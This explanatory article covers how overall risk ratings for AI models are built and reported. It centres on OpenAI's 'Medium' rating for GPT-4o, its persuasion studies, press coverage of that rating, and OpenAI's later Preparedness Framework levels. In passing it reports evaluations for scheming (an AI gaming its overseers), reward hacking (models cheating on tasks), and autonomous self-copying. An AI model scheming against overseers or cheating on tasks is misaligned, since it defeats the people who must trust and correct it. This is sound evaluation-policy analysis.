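# Overall risk ratings for AI models and the conditions behind them

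## What an overall AI risk rating leaves out

An overall AI risk rating is one word, letter or number that sums up several separate risk findings about an AI model, or about a product that runs on one. On 7 October 2026, for example, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, gave the rating "Unacceptable Risk" to ChatGPT for Teens, the mode that OpenAI turns on in its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* also gives eight narrower ratings, one for each principle the institute applies. Two are "Unacceptable", four are "High" and two are "Moderate". Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts for the assessment, and Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* says the full report is 36 pages long. Parents who see only the overall rating will not learn that the chatbot reliably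 refused explicit sexual roleplay, or that the promised safety alerts never arrived when testers used newly linked accounts.

AI developers rate their own models, usually in a system card, a document published with a model that reports its tests, safeguards and risk findings. Outside evaluators also rate models. Common Sense Media does this for families, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index meant to help businesses and other users choose a model. Regulators more often ask for ratings than issue them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to express their risk estimates in a suitable format. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the Code's examples include the single words "moderate" and "critical".

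Readers of an overall risk rating have different decisions to make, and a rating made for one reader easily reaches another. A developer may add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release. A regulator may demand further tests. Insurers often underwrite AI policies based on simulated tests of how likely a model is to make errors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) adds journalists, policy analysts and the general public to this list of readers, few of whom can judge the tests for themselves.

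### The six qualifying conditions

Every rating depends on how somebody arrived at it, and six conditions matter most. The examples below use an invented model, Heron, which does not change from one example to the next.

| Condition | Meaning | How Heron's rating changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated object | Exactly what the evaluators tested: a model version, a model without refusals, a deployed product, or a company | The model alone rates High for cyberattacks; a recipe app that uses it and cannot run code rates Low |
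| Modality | The form of input or output tested, such as text, voice or images | Heron rates Low for persuasion in writing and Medium when it speaks |
| Threshold | The cut-off that turns a measured result into a risk category | Heron solves 40% of hacking tasks, which is Medium if High starts at 50% and High if it starts at 35% |
| Comparator | The baseline for the result, such as human writers, internet search or an earlier model | Heron helps novices far more than a search engine does (High) but no more than last year's model (Low) |
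| Mitigation state | Whether the result came with or without safeguards, and which ones | Heron rates High with its filters off and Medium with them on |
| Verification scope | Which findings somebody checked, who did so, with what access and by what methods | The developer's own tests give Low; outsiders with deeper access find a failure and raise it to Medium |

It can be hard to tell exactly what a rating covers. ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI applies to accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers, rather than a separate app or model. The institute's rating covers that collection on a consumer account, so it would be a poor guide to a school's own tutoring program, even one that ran on the same model. Modality also mattered in OpenAI's "Medium" rating for GPT-4o, but it is easy to forget because so many tests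 use text alone.

The teen assessment also depends on a pass mark and a choice of comparison. The institute set a pass mark of 95% for five severe harms that it calls Red Lines, and the chatbot fell short on three. The institute then compared the teen version with ChatGPT from before the August launch. Engadget reports that the earlier version offered a hotline number in 33% of the cases that called for a crisis response, and the teen version in 23%. This is good evidence that the chatbot got worse at this task, but a before-and-after test cannot show whether it does better or worse than a rival chatbot.

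AI developers have not agreed on what to compare new models with when judging risk. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing them with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release looks acceptable beside the last one while the absolute risk climbs. If each new model were 10% riskier than its predecessor, and everyone regarded 10% as minor, the risk would nearly double after seven releases without any single comparison raising an alarm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with standard tools such as internet search but objects to comparison with every other available model, because models with weak safeguards are already widely available and would make almost anything look tolerable.

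Mitigation state is whether a rating measures inherent risk, the level before safeguards, or residual risk, the level that remains after them. Artificial Analysis mixes the two in one leaderboard. It tests closed models through their makors' own services, with whatever protections those include, but runs open-weight models (those that anyone can download) without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers. It does this to copy what a motivated wrongdoer could do, and someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But part of the difference between a closed and an open model on the leaderboard then comes from the filters. A bank that runs an open model behind its own filter would need a rating of the model with that filter in place.

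Testers and developers can even disagree about whether a safeguard was working on the day of a test. The institute's testers saw alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that the alerts depend on accumulated history. According to Engadget, OpenAI says that alerts may take a few hours to start after a parent links an account, and that a technical fault may have added to the delay. If OpenAI is right, part of the test took place before one of the product's safeguards had started working.

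External verification may be neither independent nor thorough. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers have often chosen and paid the outside assessor, set the scope of the assessment, and sometimes kept a veto over publication. Assessors who see only a model's outputs also tend to miss risks that deeper access would expose. The Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it rates, but says it keeps full editorial independence. Such funding would be expected to make a rating more lenient, so it gives little reason to doubt a harsh one.

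### Capability, tendency and risk

Even when ratings share all six conditions, one may measure what a model can do, another what it tends to do, and a third what harm is likely once people use it.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition of capability from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Failing a test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since the testers may have given the model too few attempts, too little computing time or poor tools.

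*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a model's propensities as systematic tendencies in its behaviour and tests four of them, including risk aversion and giving opinions on matters beyond its knowledge. Models with similar capabilities differed in these tendencies, and the differences predicted how well they did on tasks. Propensity is harder to measure than capability because it varies with the model's surroundings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the less a deployer knows about the conditions an AI agent will meet, the more the agent's evaluation has to rely on capability. Published evaluations also tend to focus on capability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, contains one propensity test, on honesty, and describes it as an initial step.

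An AI model's risk depends partly on the world outside the model. *CENTRY* (2026) defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do and adding up the results. On this definition, risk is "not an intrinsic scalar property of an AI model considered in isolation", since the same model leads to different outcomes when different people use it.

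*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the several steps needed to turn a test score into a risk estimate. The analyst first estimates the harm that attackers would do with little or no AI, based on how often they act, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then judge how far a given benchmark score should shift those estimates. Finally, a simulation draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm.

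In a simplified example, 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year. Each attack has a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack causes $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate adds $10 million a year. With 500 such groups, the same model adds $50 million, although its test score is unchanged.

Older industries write their limits in terms of risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues contrast these figures with the capability thresholds that AI companies use as a stand-in for risk. "High" in a company's framework may thus mean that a model is highly capable, with no estimate of how often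 harm would follow. (Software security has a similar distinction between the severity of a flaw and the risk it poses.)

A test that stands in for a real attack can be better evidence that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses HonestCyberEval, a test that gives the model the passages of code that contain planted vulnerabilities. A model that fails with that much help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but passing is much weaker evidence that it could, because real targets come without such hints.

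### Aggregation rules and what they hide

An evaluator who reports several results as one rating needs a rule for combining them. Three common rules are to take the highest category, take the average, or compute a weighted composite, in which some results count more than others.

Different rules, each applied correctly, can give the same model different overall ratings. Suppose a model called Heron is rated High for cyberattacks and Low for biological weapons, persuasion and autonomy. A rule that uses the highest category rating makes Heron High overall. If Low counts as 1, Medium as 2, High as 3 and Critical as 4, Heron's average is 1.5, halfway between Low and Medium. A composite that gives cyberattacks half the weight and splits the rest equally comes to 2, which is Medium.

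The strength of the highest-category rule is that a severe finding in any category always shows in the overall rating, but the rule hides how the individual categories were rated. With four categories and four levels, an overall "Medium" means that every category is Low or Medium and at least one is Medium. That leaves 15 possible profiles, which are the 2⁴ = 16 combinations of Low and Medium minus the one where every category is Low. Four of these profiles have a single Medium category, and one has all four at Medium. A buyer who cares only about cyberattacks learns very little from the overall rating, since that category is Medium in eight of the 15 profiles and Low in the other seven.

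The overall label is less specific at higher risk levels. "High" covers 3⁴ − 2⁴ = 65 profiles and "Critical" covers 4⁴ − 3⁴ = 175. If the evaluator also rates each category separately for text and voice, the label summarizes eight results, and "Medium" alone covers 2⁸ − 1 = 255 profiles. These counts are not probabilities, and some profiles will be much rarer than others, but a reader can't tell from the label which one applies.

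Averaging lets a good result offset a bad one. An average of exactly 2 can come from 31 profiles, including Critical, Medium, Low, Low. Averaging also assumes that the step from Low to Medium is as large as the step from High to Critical, which nobody has established. It can hide weak answers inside a category too. On the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built, scores drop by 14 to 37 points when only the worst answer to each item counts.

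A weighted composite reflects its designer's priorities, often for good reason. Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. If the weights were two to one, for example, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80. A model that refused 75% and answered 90% would get the same score, although it would let through two and a half times as many harmful requests. The index does not yet cover bias, manipulation or data privacy, so they have no effect on the score.

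Multiplied scores have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. That range would result if each factor ran from 1 to 4. A score of 16 could then mean a hazard that is very likely, trivial and hard to notice, or one that is very unlikely, grave and equally hard to notice. The assessors had a more basic complaint, which was that they could not tell how the developer scored each factor.

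### Why people issue single ratings, and how the conditions get lost

There is still a serious case for a single rating. People have to decide quickly. A parent choosing whether to allow a chatbot this evening will not read 36 pages, so a long report won't help them. Some decisions are also yes-or-no. If one dangerous category is enough to stop a release, the highest-category rule gives the person in charge the information they need.

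When evaluators don't give an overall rating, people who know the data less well can still make their own. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security, lists each model's results by benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it gives a 1.4% chance that one attempt at chemical misuse breaks the safeguards, a 2.9% chance for biological misuse, and a 0.8% rate of reward hacking, which is the share of runs in which the model cheated on a task. The average of these figures, 1.7%, would not be the probability of any particular event. Yet the headline of Whitehead (2026), *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, goes on to rank the models by saying that open ones fare worst.

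So single ratings will persist, and it matters how they get separated from their conditions. Sometimes the issuer publishes too little, as with the 1-to-64 score. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds a wider lack of detail in public reports of safety evaluations. Readers cannot recover a threshold or comparator that the issuer never disclosed.

In other cases, the issuer publishes the details behind a rating, but people who repeat the rating leave them out. The Youth AI Safety Institute put its eight narrower ratings on the same page as the overall one. The page title of *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, mentions "unacceptable risk", teenagers and the third-party testing, but not the eight ratings or the pass mark. Anyone who doubts the headline can recover the missing details by looking up the assessment.

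Publishing a rating's conditions does not ensure that people understand them. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore a dashboard they had designed to make its assumptions visible. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. The researchers used a small convenience sample, and the answers measure confidence rather than comprehension. Still, the participants had the evidence one click away and time to explore it, which is more than most readers of a risk rating have.

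## OpenAI's "Medium" rating for GPT-4o

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI launched in May 2024. It accepts text, audio, images and video, and can answer in text, speech or images. On 8 August, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gave the model an overall risk rating of "Medium" because of one borderline result, for written political persuasion. OpenAI rated the model Low for spoken persuasion and in the other risk categories.

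### From five results to one word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines the levels. It is a set of rules for tracking catastrophic risks, which are those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It has four risk categories (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) and four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical). OpenAI called its thresholds for Medium and above "speculative" and expected to refine them.

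OpenAI tested GPT-4o in each category. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee inside the company, then reviewed the results and recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for the other three. OpenAI used the highest category rating as the overall rating.

| Category | What OpenAI tested | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% at high-school level, 0% at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
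| Biological threats | Whether the model helped experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat | Too little help to reach Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Tasks a model would need to copy itself and acquire resources | No complete success in 100 trials | Low |
| Persuasion, text | AI articles and chatbots against articles by professional writers | No more persuasive in aggregate, ahead in 3 of 12 instances | Medium, marginally |
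| Persuasion, voice | AI audio clips and conversations against human ones | 78% and 65% of the human effect | Low |

OpenAI used the highest rating at two steps. It rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion by text and Low for persuasion by voice, so the persuasion category was Medium. The other three categories were Low, so persuasion alone made the overall rating Medium. Averaging the four categories, with Low as 1 and Medium as 2, would have given 1.25, much closer to Low.

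The three Low ratings are weak evidence about voice. OpenAI notes in the PDF version of the card that most of these evaluations focused on text and vision, and only persuasion had its own audio study. OpenAI still concluded that voice "doesn't meaningfully increase" the risks that the framework covers. This is a judgement rather than a test result, though it is plausible for hacking, since instructions for a cyberattack are no more useful when a model reads them aloud.

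The Medium rating also describes the model without safeguards. In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI planned to rate every category both without and with safeguards, and the framework's sample scorecard has a column for each. The GPT-4o card has only one rating per category, so readers can't tell how much persuasion risk remained in ChatGPT once OpenAI's safeguards were in place.

Whether GPT-4o was rated Low or Medium hardly mattered for the release decision, because OpenAI's framework allowed it to deploy any model that scored Medium or below after mitigations. A High score after mitigations would have prevented release, but most of the public attention went to the crossing from Low to Medium.

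### The text study

OpenAI pre-registered its persuasion thresholds, meaning the researchers recorded them before seeing the data and could not move them to suit the result. The card does not give their values, and the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defines the levels only in words. A model is Low if its content persuades about as well as a low-quality article. It is Medium if it matches typical human-written content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a one-to-one conversation with a randomly assigned person. It is High if it matches a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

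OpenAI rated GPT-4o's articles and chatbots Medium, although they were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers. Under these definitions, a model only has to be comparable to human writers to reach Medium. OpenAI reasoned that a model can produce such content at almost no cost, which could affect politics or marketing in the same way as hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

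In the study, OpenAI measured how far each kind of content shifted participants' opinions on abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. The card's chart separates liberal from conservative participants and AI articles from AI chatbots. Three topics, two political groups and two AI formats make 12 comparisons, which are probably the "twelve instances" in the text. The AI content shifted opinions more in three of them.

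How impressive three wins out of 12 is depends on what OpenAI meant by "exceeded", which the text of the card does not define. If it means only that the AI's average effect was higher, an AI as persuasive as the professionals should win about six of the 12 comparisons, and it would win three or fewer only about 7% of the time. Three wins would then suggest that GPT-4o was somewhat less persuasive than the professionals. If "exceeded" instead means a statistically significant lead, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, chance alone would produce three or more such leads only about 2% of the time. The three wins would then be decent evidence that GPT-4o beat professionals on some topics with some audiences. Both calculations treat the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true because the AI articles and the AI chatbots were compared with the same human articles.

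The chatbots also had an advantage because OpenAI compared them with articles, which cannot answer a reader's objections. If professional writers had chatted with each participant instead, they might have done better than their articles did, and the chatbots would then have looked weaker.

### The voice study

For voice, OpenAI used a different method, with more than 3,800 participants in US states where three forecasters considered the Senate race safe for one party. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI then measured the shift in participants' hypothetical party preferences and surveyed them again a week later.

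| Speaker and format | Effect immediately | Effect one week later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human, conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o, audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human, audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

The card's chart is hard to read as plain text, so the positions of the immediate values and the two human follow-up values are inferred. They fit the percentages in OpenAI's text, since 5.74 is 65% of 8.85 and 6.08 is 78% of 7.82.

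The follow-up is a reason for caution about the immediate effects. After a week, the conversations with GPT-4o had kept about 14% of their effect and those with humans about 20%. The negative value for GPT-4o's clips would mean that listeners had moved slightly the other way, but no margin of error is given, and the true value could easily be zero. After the final survey, OpenAI also played participants clips supporting the opposing view to limit any lasting influence.

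The studies cannot show that GPT-4o persuades better in writing than in speech, although the two ratings suggest it. One study measured opinions on particular topics, while the other measured party preference. They also used different human comparisons: a human article for the written chatbot, and a human conversation, the most persuasive of the four conditions, for the spoken one. GPT-4o's conversations would have reached 73% of the human effect, rather than 65%, if they had been compared with the human audio clip.

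The 65% and 78% results count as Low, although one could reasonably call 78% comparable to a conversation with a typical person, which is the requirement for Medium. OpenAI presumably used its pre-registered cut-off to decide, but readers who don't know the cut-off can't check how close voice came to Medium.

### Who checked the findings

No outside party appears to have checked the result that set the overall rating. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that an internal team had created the preparedness evaluations, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is 'medium' risk*. The recommendation to rate persuasion as borderline Medium also came from inside OpenAI.

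Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, ran other tests on GPT-4o after OpenAI had released the model's text output. METR, which evaluates what AI models can do on their own, gave it long tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found no significant increase in capability over the earlier GPT-4, according to OpenAI's PDF of the card. The PDF gives the number of tasks as 86 and the web version gives it as 77, although both carry the same date. Apollo Research tested for scheming, which it defines as an AI gaming its overseers to achieve a goal, and judged it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming.

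For biological threats, OpenAI designed the questions and scoring guides with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous pathogens. Helping to build a test is useful, but it is different from checking the answers.

OpenAI also recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, and gave them access between March and June 2024. They did not produce the persuasion rating, but they explored misinformation among many other subjects. Some worried that false claims would be more persuasive when the model spoke them with emotion, and OpenAI cites its persuasion studies in response.

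In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing results or by reviewing methods. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership would decide when. The card's account of third-party assessments includes work by METR and Apollo but no audit of the persuasion studies.

OpenAI assessed its own model, but that does not make the rating wrong. It rounded a marginal result up to Medium, when a company that wanted to look safe could have rounded it down. But rounding up had little consequence for OpenAI, because it could still sell a Medium model. It would have been more useful to audit how far the result was from High.

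### How the rating spread

News reports tended to preserve either the structure of the overall rating or the details of the persuasion result. The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses 'medium risk' for political persuasion via text*, a story from the Indian news agency IANS, kept the persuasion details: the split between text and voice, the word "marginally", the pre-registered thresholds, the professional writers, the three instances out of 12 and the one-week follow-up. Its headline also limits the rating to text. But the story left out the overall rating, the three Low categories and the fact that the rating came before mitigations, so readers could not learn from it that OpenAI had also rated the whole model Medium.

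The extract from The Verge on beSpacific, a research blog, has the reverse pattern. It explains that the overall level came from the highest of four categories, that the other three were Low, and that GPT-4o's writing was no more persuasive overall. It omits voice, the threshold and the word "borderline". Business Today's *GPT-4o model is medium risk according to OpenAI's latest assessment* (2024) also keeps the highest-category rule and the Low ratings.

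The Verge also described the three instances as "some writing samples" that could be better than human text. OpenAI was counting comparisons between groups of participants, and some of those comparisons involved chatbots rather than writing samples. The result of three out of 12 does not show that GPT-4o out-persuades humans about a quarter of the time, because OpenAI did not count how many individual contests the AI won. A model that led in three of 12 comparisons could have won far more, or far fewer, than a quarter of the individual contests.

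Some retellings misstated who did the testing. *OpenAI's GPT-4o* (Crowley, 2024) reported the three Low categories and quoted OpenAI's sentence on the aggregate result in full, but it credited external red teamers with testing all four categories, so readers would think outsiders had established the persuasion finding. It also omitted the Low rating for voice and the word "marginally", and its headline ends in "Unsafe?".

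Headlines could also link the rating to an unrelated finding. Candid.Technology's *GPT-4o is 'unlikely' to cause catastrophe; gets 'medium' risk score* makes two claims that sound like one assessment. "Unlikely" closely resembles Apollo's conclusion about scheming, which played no part in the Medium rating. In The Telegraph (India), *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model comes with 'medium' risk* (Paul, 2024) has a subheading about users becoming emotionally attached to the chatbot's voice. OpenAI discussed that possibility in the card but gave it no risk level, and its only rating for voice was Low.

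BitDegree's *OpenAI's GPT-4o Assessed for Political Influence, Deemed "Medium Risk"* names the category in its headline and also mentions generated text and the three categories rated Low. The cryptocurrency site CoinGape got the mitigation state backwards in the highlights of *OpenAI Releases GPT-4o System Card to Boost AI Safety*, which say that OpenAI "addresses medium risk in persuasion with new mitigations". OpenAI gave the rating before mitigations, and its section on persuasion describes no new safeguard against it.

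The worst distortion is in ConductAtlas' *Persuasion and Influence Operations Risk*, an entry in a subscription service that tracks companies' policies. Under the heading "original clause language", it presents a passage about GPT-4o giving meaningful assistance to influence operations without meeting the threshold for Critical risk. That passage does not appear in the persuasion section of OpenAI's card, which reports opinion studies and does not mention influence operations. The passage also skips the High level, which lies between Medium and Critical. The entry carries a "verified" mark and a digital fingerprint of the stored file, which can show that the file has not changed but not that the quotation came from it.

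### Does the label outlast its qualifiers?

In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (2026), Saman Samadi uses GPT-4o to argue that a risk label is more durable than the evidence behind it. He writes that "'Medium' travels more readily than 'marginally cross.'" Readers may remember the category but forget that the result was next to the boundary. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), Samadi calls this danger "scorecard compression." A scorecard helps readers quickly see which category drove the rating, but it can separate the rating from the method that produced it.

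Samadi reached this view by reading OpenAI's documents closely and did not survey how others repeated the rating, so the press coverage is a fair test of his prediction. Six of the nine headlines above contain the word "medium", and none contains "borderline" or "marginally". The sample is small and not random, but it fits his argument.

The coverage also suggests that some conditions are reported much more often than others. Several outlets reported the three Low categories, and several mentioned that the comparison was with human writing. Both are easy to explain in a sentence. Fewer mentioned that the rating applied before mitigations, perhaps because this means little to readers who don't know that OpenAI's framework has two kinds of score. An evaluator could therefore predict which conditions are most likely to be left out.

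Journalists could have reported the conditions, since they were in the card. Samadi calls the document "relatively strong" because a reader can reconstruct how the evidence led to the rating. The conditions would also have fit in a headline. "GPT-4o rated borderline medium risk for written persuasion" is no longer than several of the headlines that ran.

But OpenAI itself dropped the qualifiers first. Its card reports that the advisory group recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion "before mitigations", then two sentences later gives the overall score as simply "medium". The highest-category rule doesn't preserve qualifiers, so a marginal result and a secure one produce the same overall rating. A journalist who copied that rating accurately would therefore omit both conditions.

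OpenAI also left out the numerical thresholds, the meaning of "exceeded" and any rating after mitigations. The definition of Medium was public, but in a separate document from the previous year. Samadi's claim that readers can reconstruct the chain of reasoning is too generous. They can follow it as far as the study results, but then have to trust OpenAI that those results fell just above one undisclosed threshold and below another.

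Blame therefore depends on the condition. Journalists are mostly responsible for leaving out the distinction between text and voice, which OpenAI stated plainly. OpenAI is responsible for the missing thresholds and for an overall rating that was less precise than its own advisory group recommended. ConductAtlas is a separate case because it published words that aren't in the card's persuasion section, which no improvement to the card would have prevented.

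### Persuasion since 2024

GPT-4o's "Medium" rating comes from an earlier version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version uses High and Critical capability thresholds. According to Samadi, it tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion.

Evidence about AI persuasion has meanwhile become much stronger. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities posted a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They have since revised it and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four pre-registered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

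In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral subject. Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions 4.7 points more than the control chats did, and the AI shifted them 8.2 points more than those recruits. The AI beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

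The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. These debaters still lost by 4.1 points. The AI had been writing 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

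They attribute most of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the tie itself, because slowing the AI also changed the length and timing of its messages.

An AI was also more effective than professional fundraisers at persuading participants to donate money. Each tried to get them to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had previously raised money. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

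As in OpenAI's voice study, most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

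These findings do not show that OpenAI was wrong in 2024. The 2026 researchers tested mostly newer models, told them to persuade by providing information, and compared them with people in live conversation rather than with professionally written articles. ChatGPT-4o was one of the AI persuaders, but the main results combine several models.

The results show how outdated the old scale is. Under the 2023 definitions, a model reached Medium by being as persuasive as a conversation with a typical person, and Hackenburg and colleagues found AI with nearly three times the effect of ordinary people. It is impossible to say whether that would count as High, since nobody can compare a 14-minute text chat with a "country-wide change agent". The result can't be applied to voice either. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes at an ordinary speaking pace, so a talking AI would lose much of the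 speed that gave the text-based AI its advantage.

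## OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scorecard it had used to rate GPT-4o "Medium" with a second version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now rates a model's capabilities in three tracked categories and uses only two named levels, High and Critical. It no longer combines the category ratings into an overall rating.

### Three categories and two thresholds

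OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. A capability must meet five criteria to be tracked. It must have a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new (nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead.

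| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
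| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

Two of the High thresholds compare a model with the tools available in 2021. Keeping the year fixed guards against the "boiling frog" effect, in which a large increase in capability goes unnoticed because each model is only slightly better than the previous year's.

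A High level in any category requires OpenAI to secure the model against theft. Before releasing a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse. Before using a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale inside the company, it must have safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. A Critical level requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards in 2025. OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified them.

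In 2023 OpenAI tied release to a model's score after mitigations. It has since dropped what it calls the "flawed approach" of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model, and now assesses each safeguard separately. A model can therefore be rated Critical and still be on sale. OpenAI publishes a level for capability but not for residual risk, for which it gives only a yes-or-no statement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This statement is the closest remaining thing to an overall rating, but it is the same for every released model, because release requires a yes.

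OpenAI says it removed Low and Medium because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, replies that the lower levels still helped outsiders judge how capable each model was. That information was already missing for the first models under the new framework, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI says neither reached High in any category, which would be true of a model that barely missed High in all three and of one that came nowhere near it.

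### Who decides, and on what evidence

The Safety Advisory Group still judges the evidence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, and they can reject its recommendations or decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but OpenAI does not require it to.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, most of which are substitutes for testing a capability that is too dangerous or slow to test directly. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. The group can then ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. Passing an indicative threshold does not by itself determine the level, because the group also considers how far it can trust each test.

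OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings and with the best available tools. This approximates what a determined attacker could get out of the model, though OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound. The system tested for a High or Critical level is therefore often different from the product customers use.

### "Reached", "treated as" and "cannot rule out"

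OpenAI words its level assignments in three ways. When it says a model has reached High, it believes the model has the capability. When it says it is treating a model as High, it is applying the High safeguards without having established that the model has the capability. When it says it cannot rule out Critical, it is still investigating.

| Date | Model | Category | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
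| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Meets Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra | Biology and chemistry | "Reaches" High in one passage, "precautionarily treated as High" in another |
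| 3 September 2026 | Astra | AI self-improvement | Does not reach High |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry | Treated as High |

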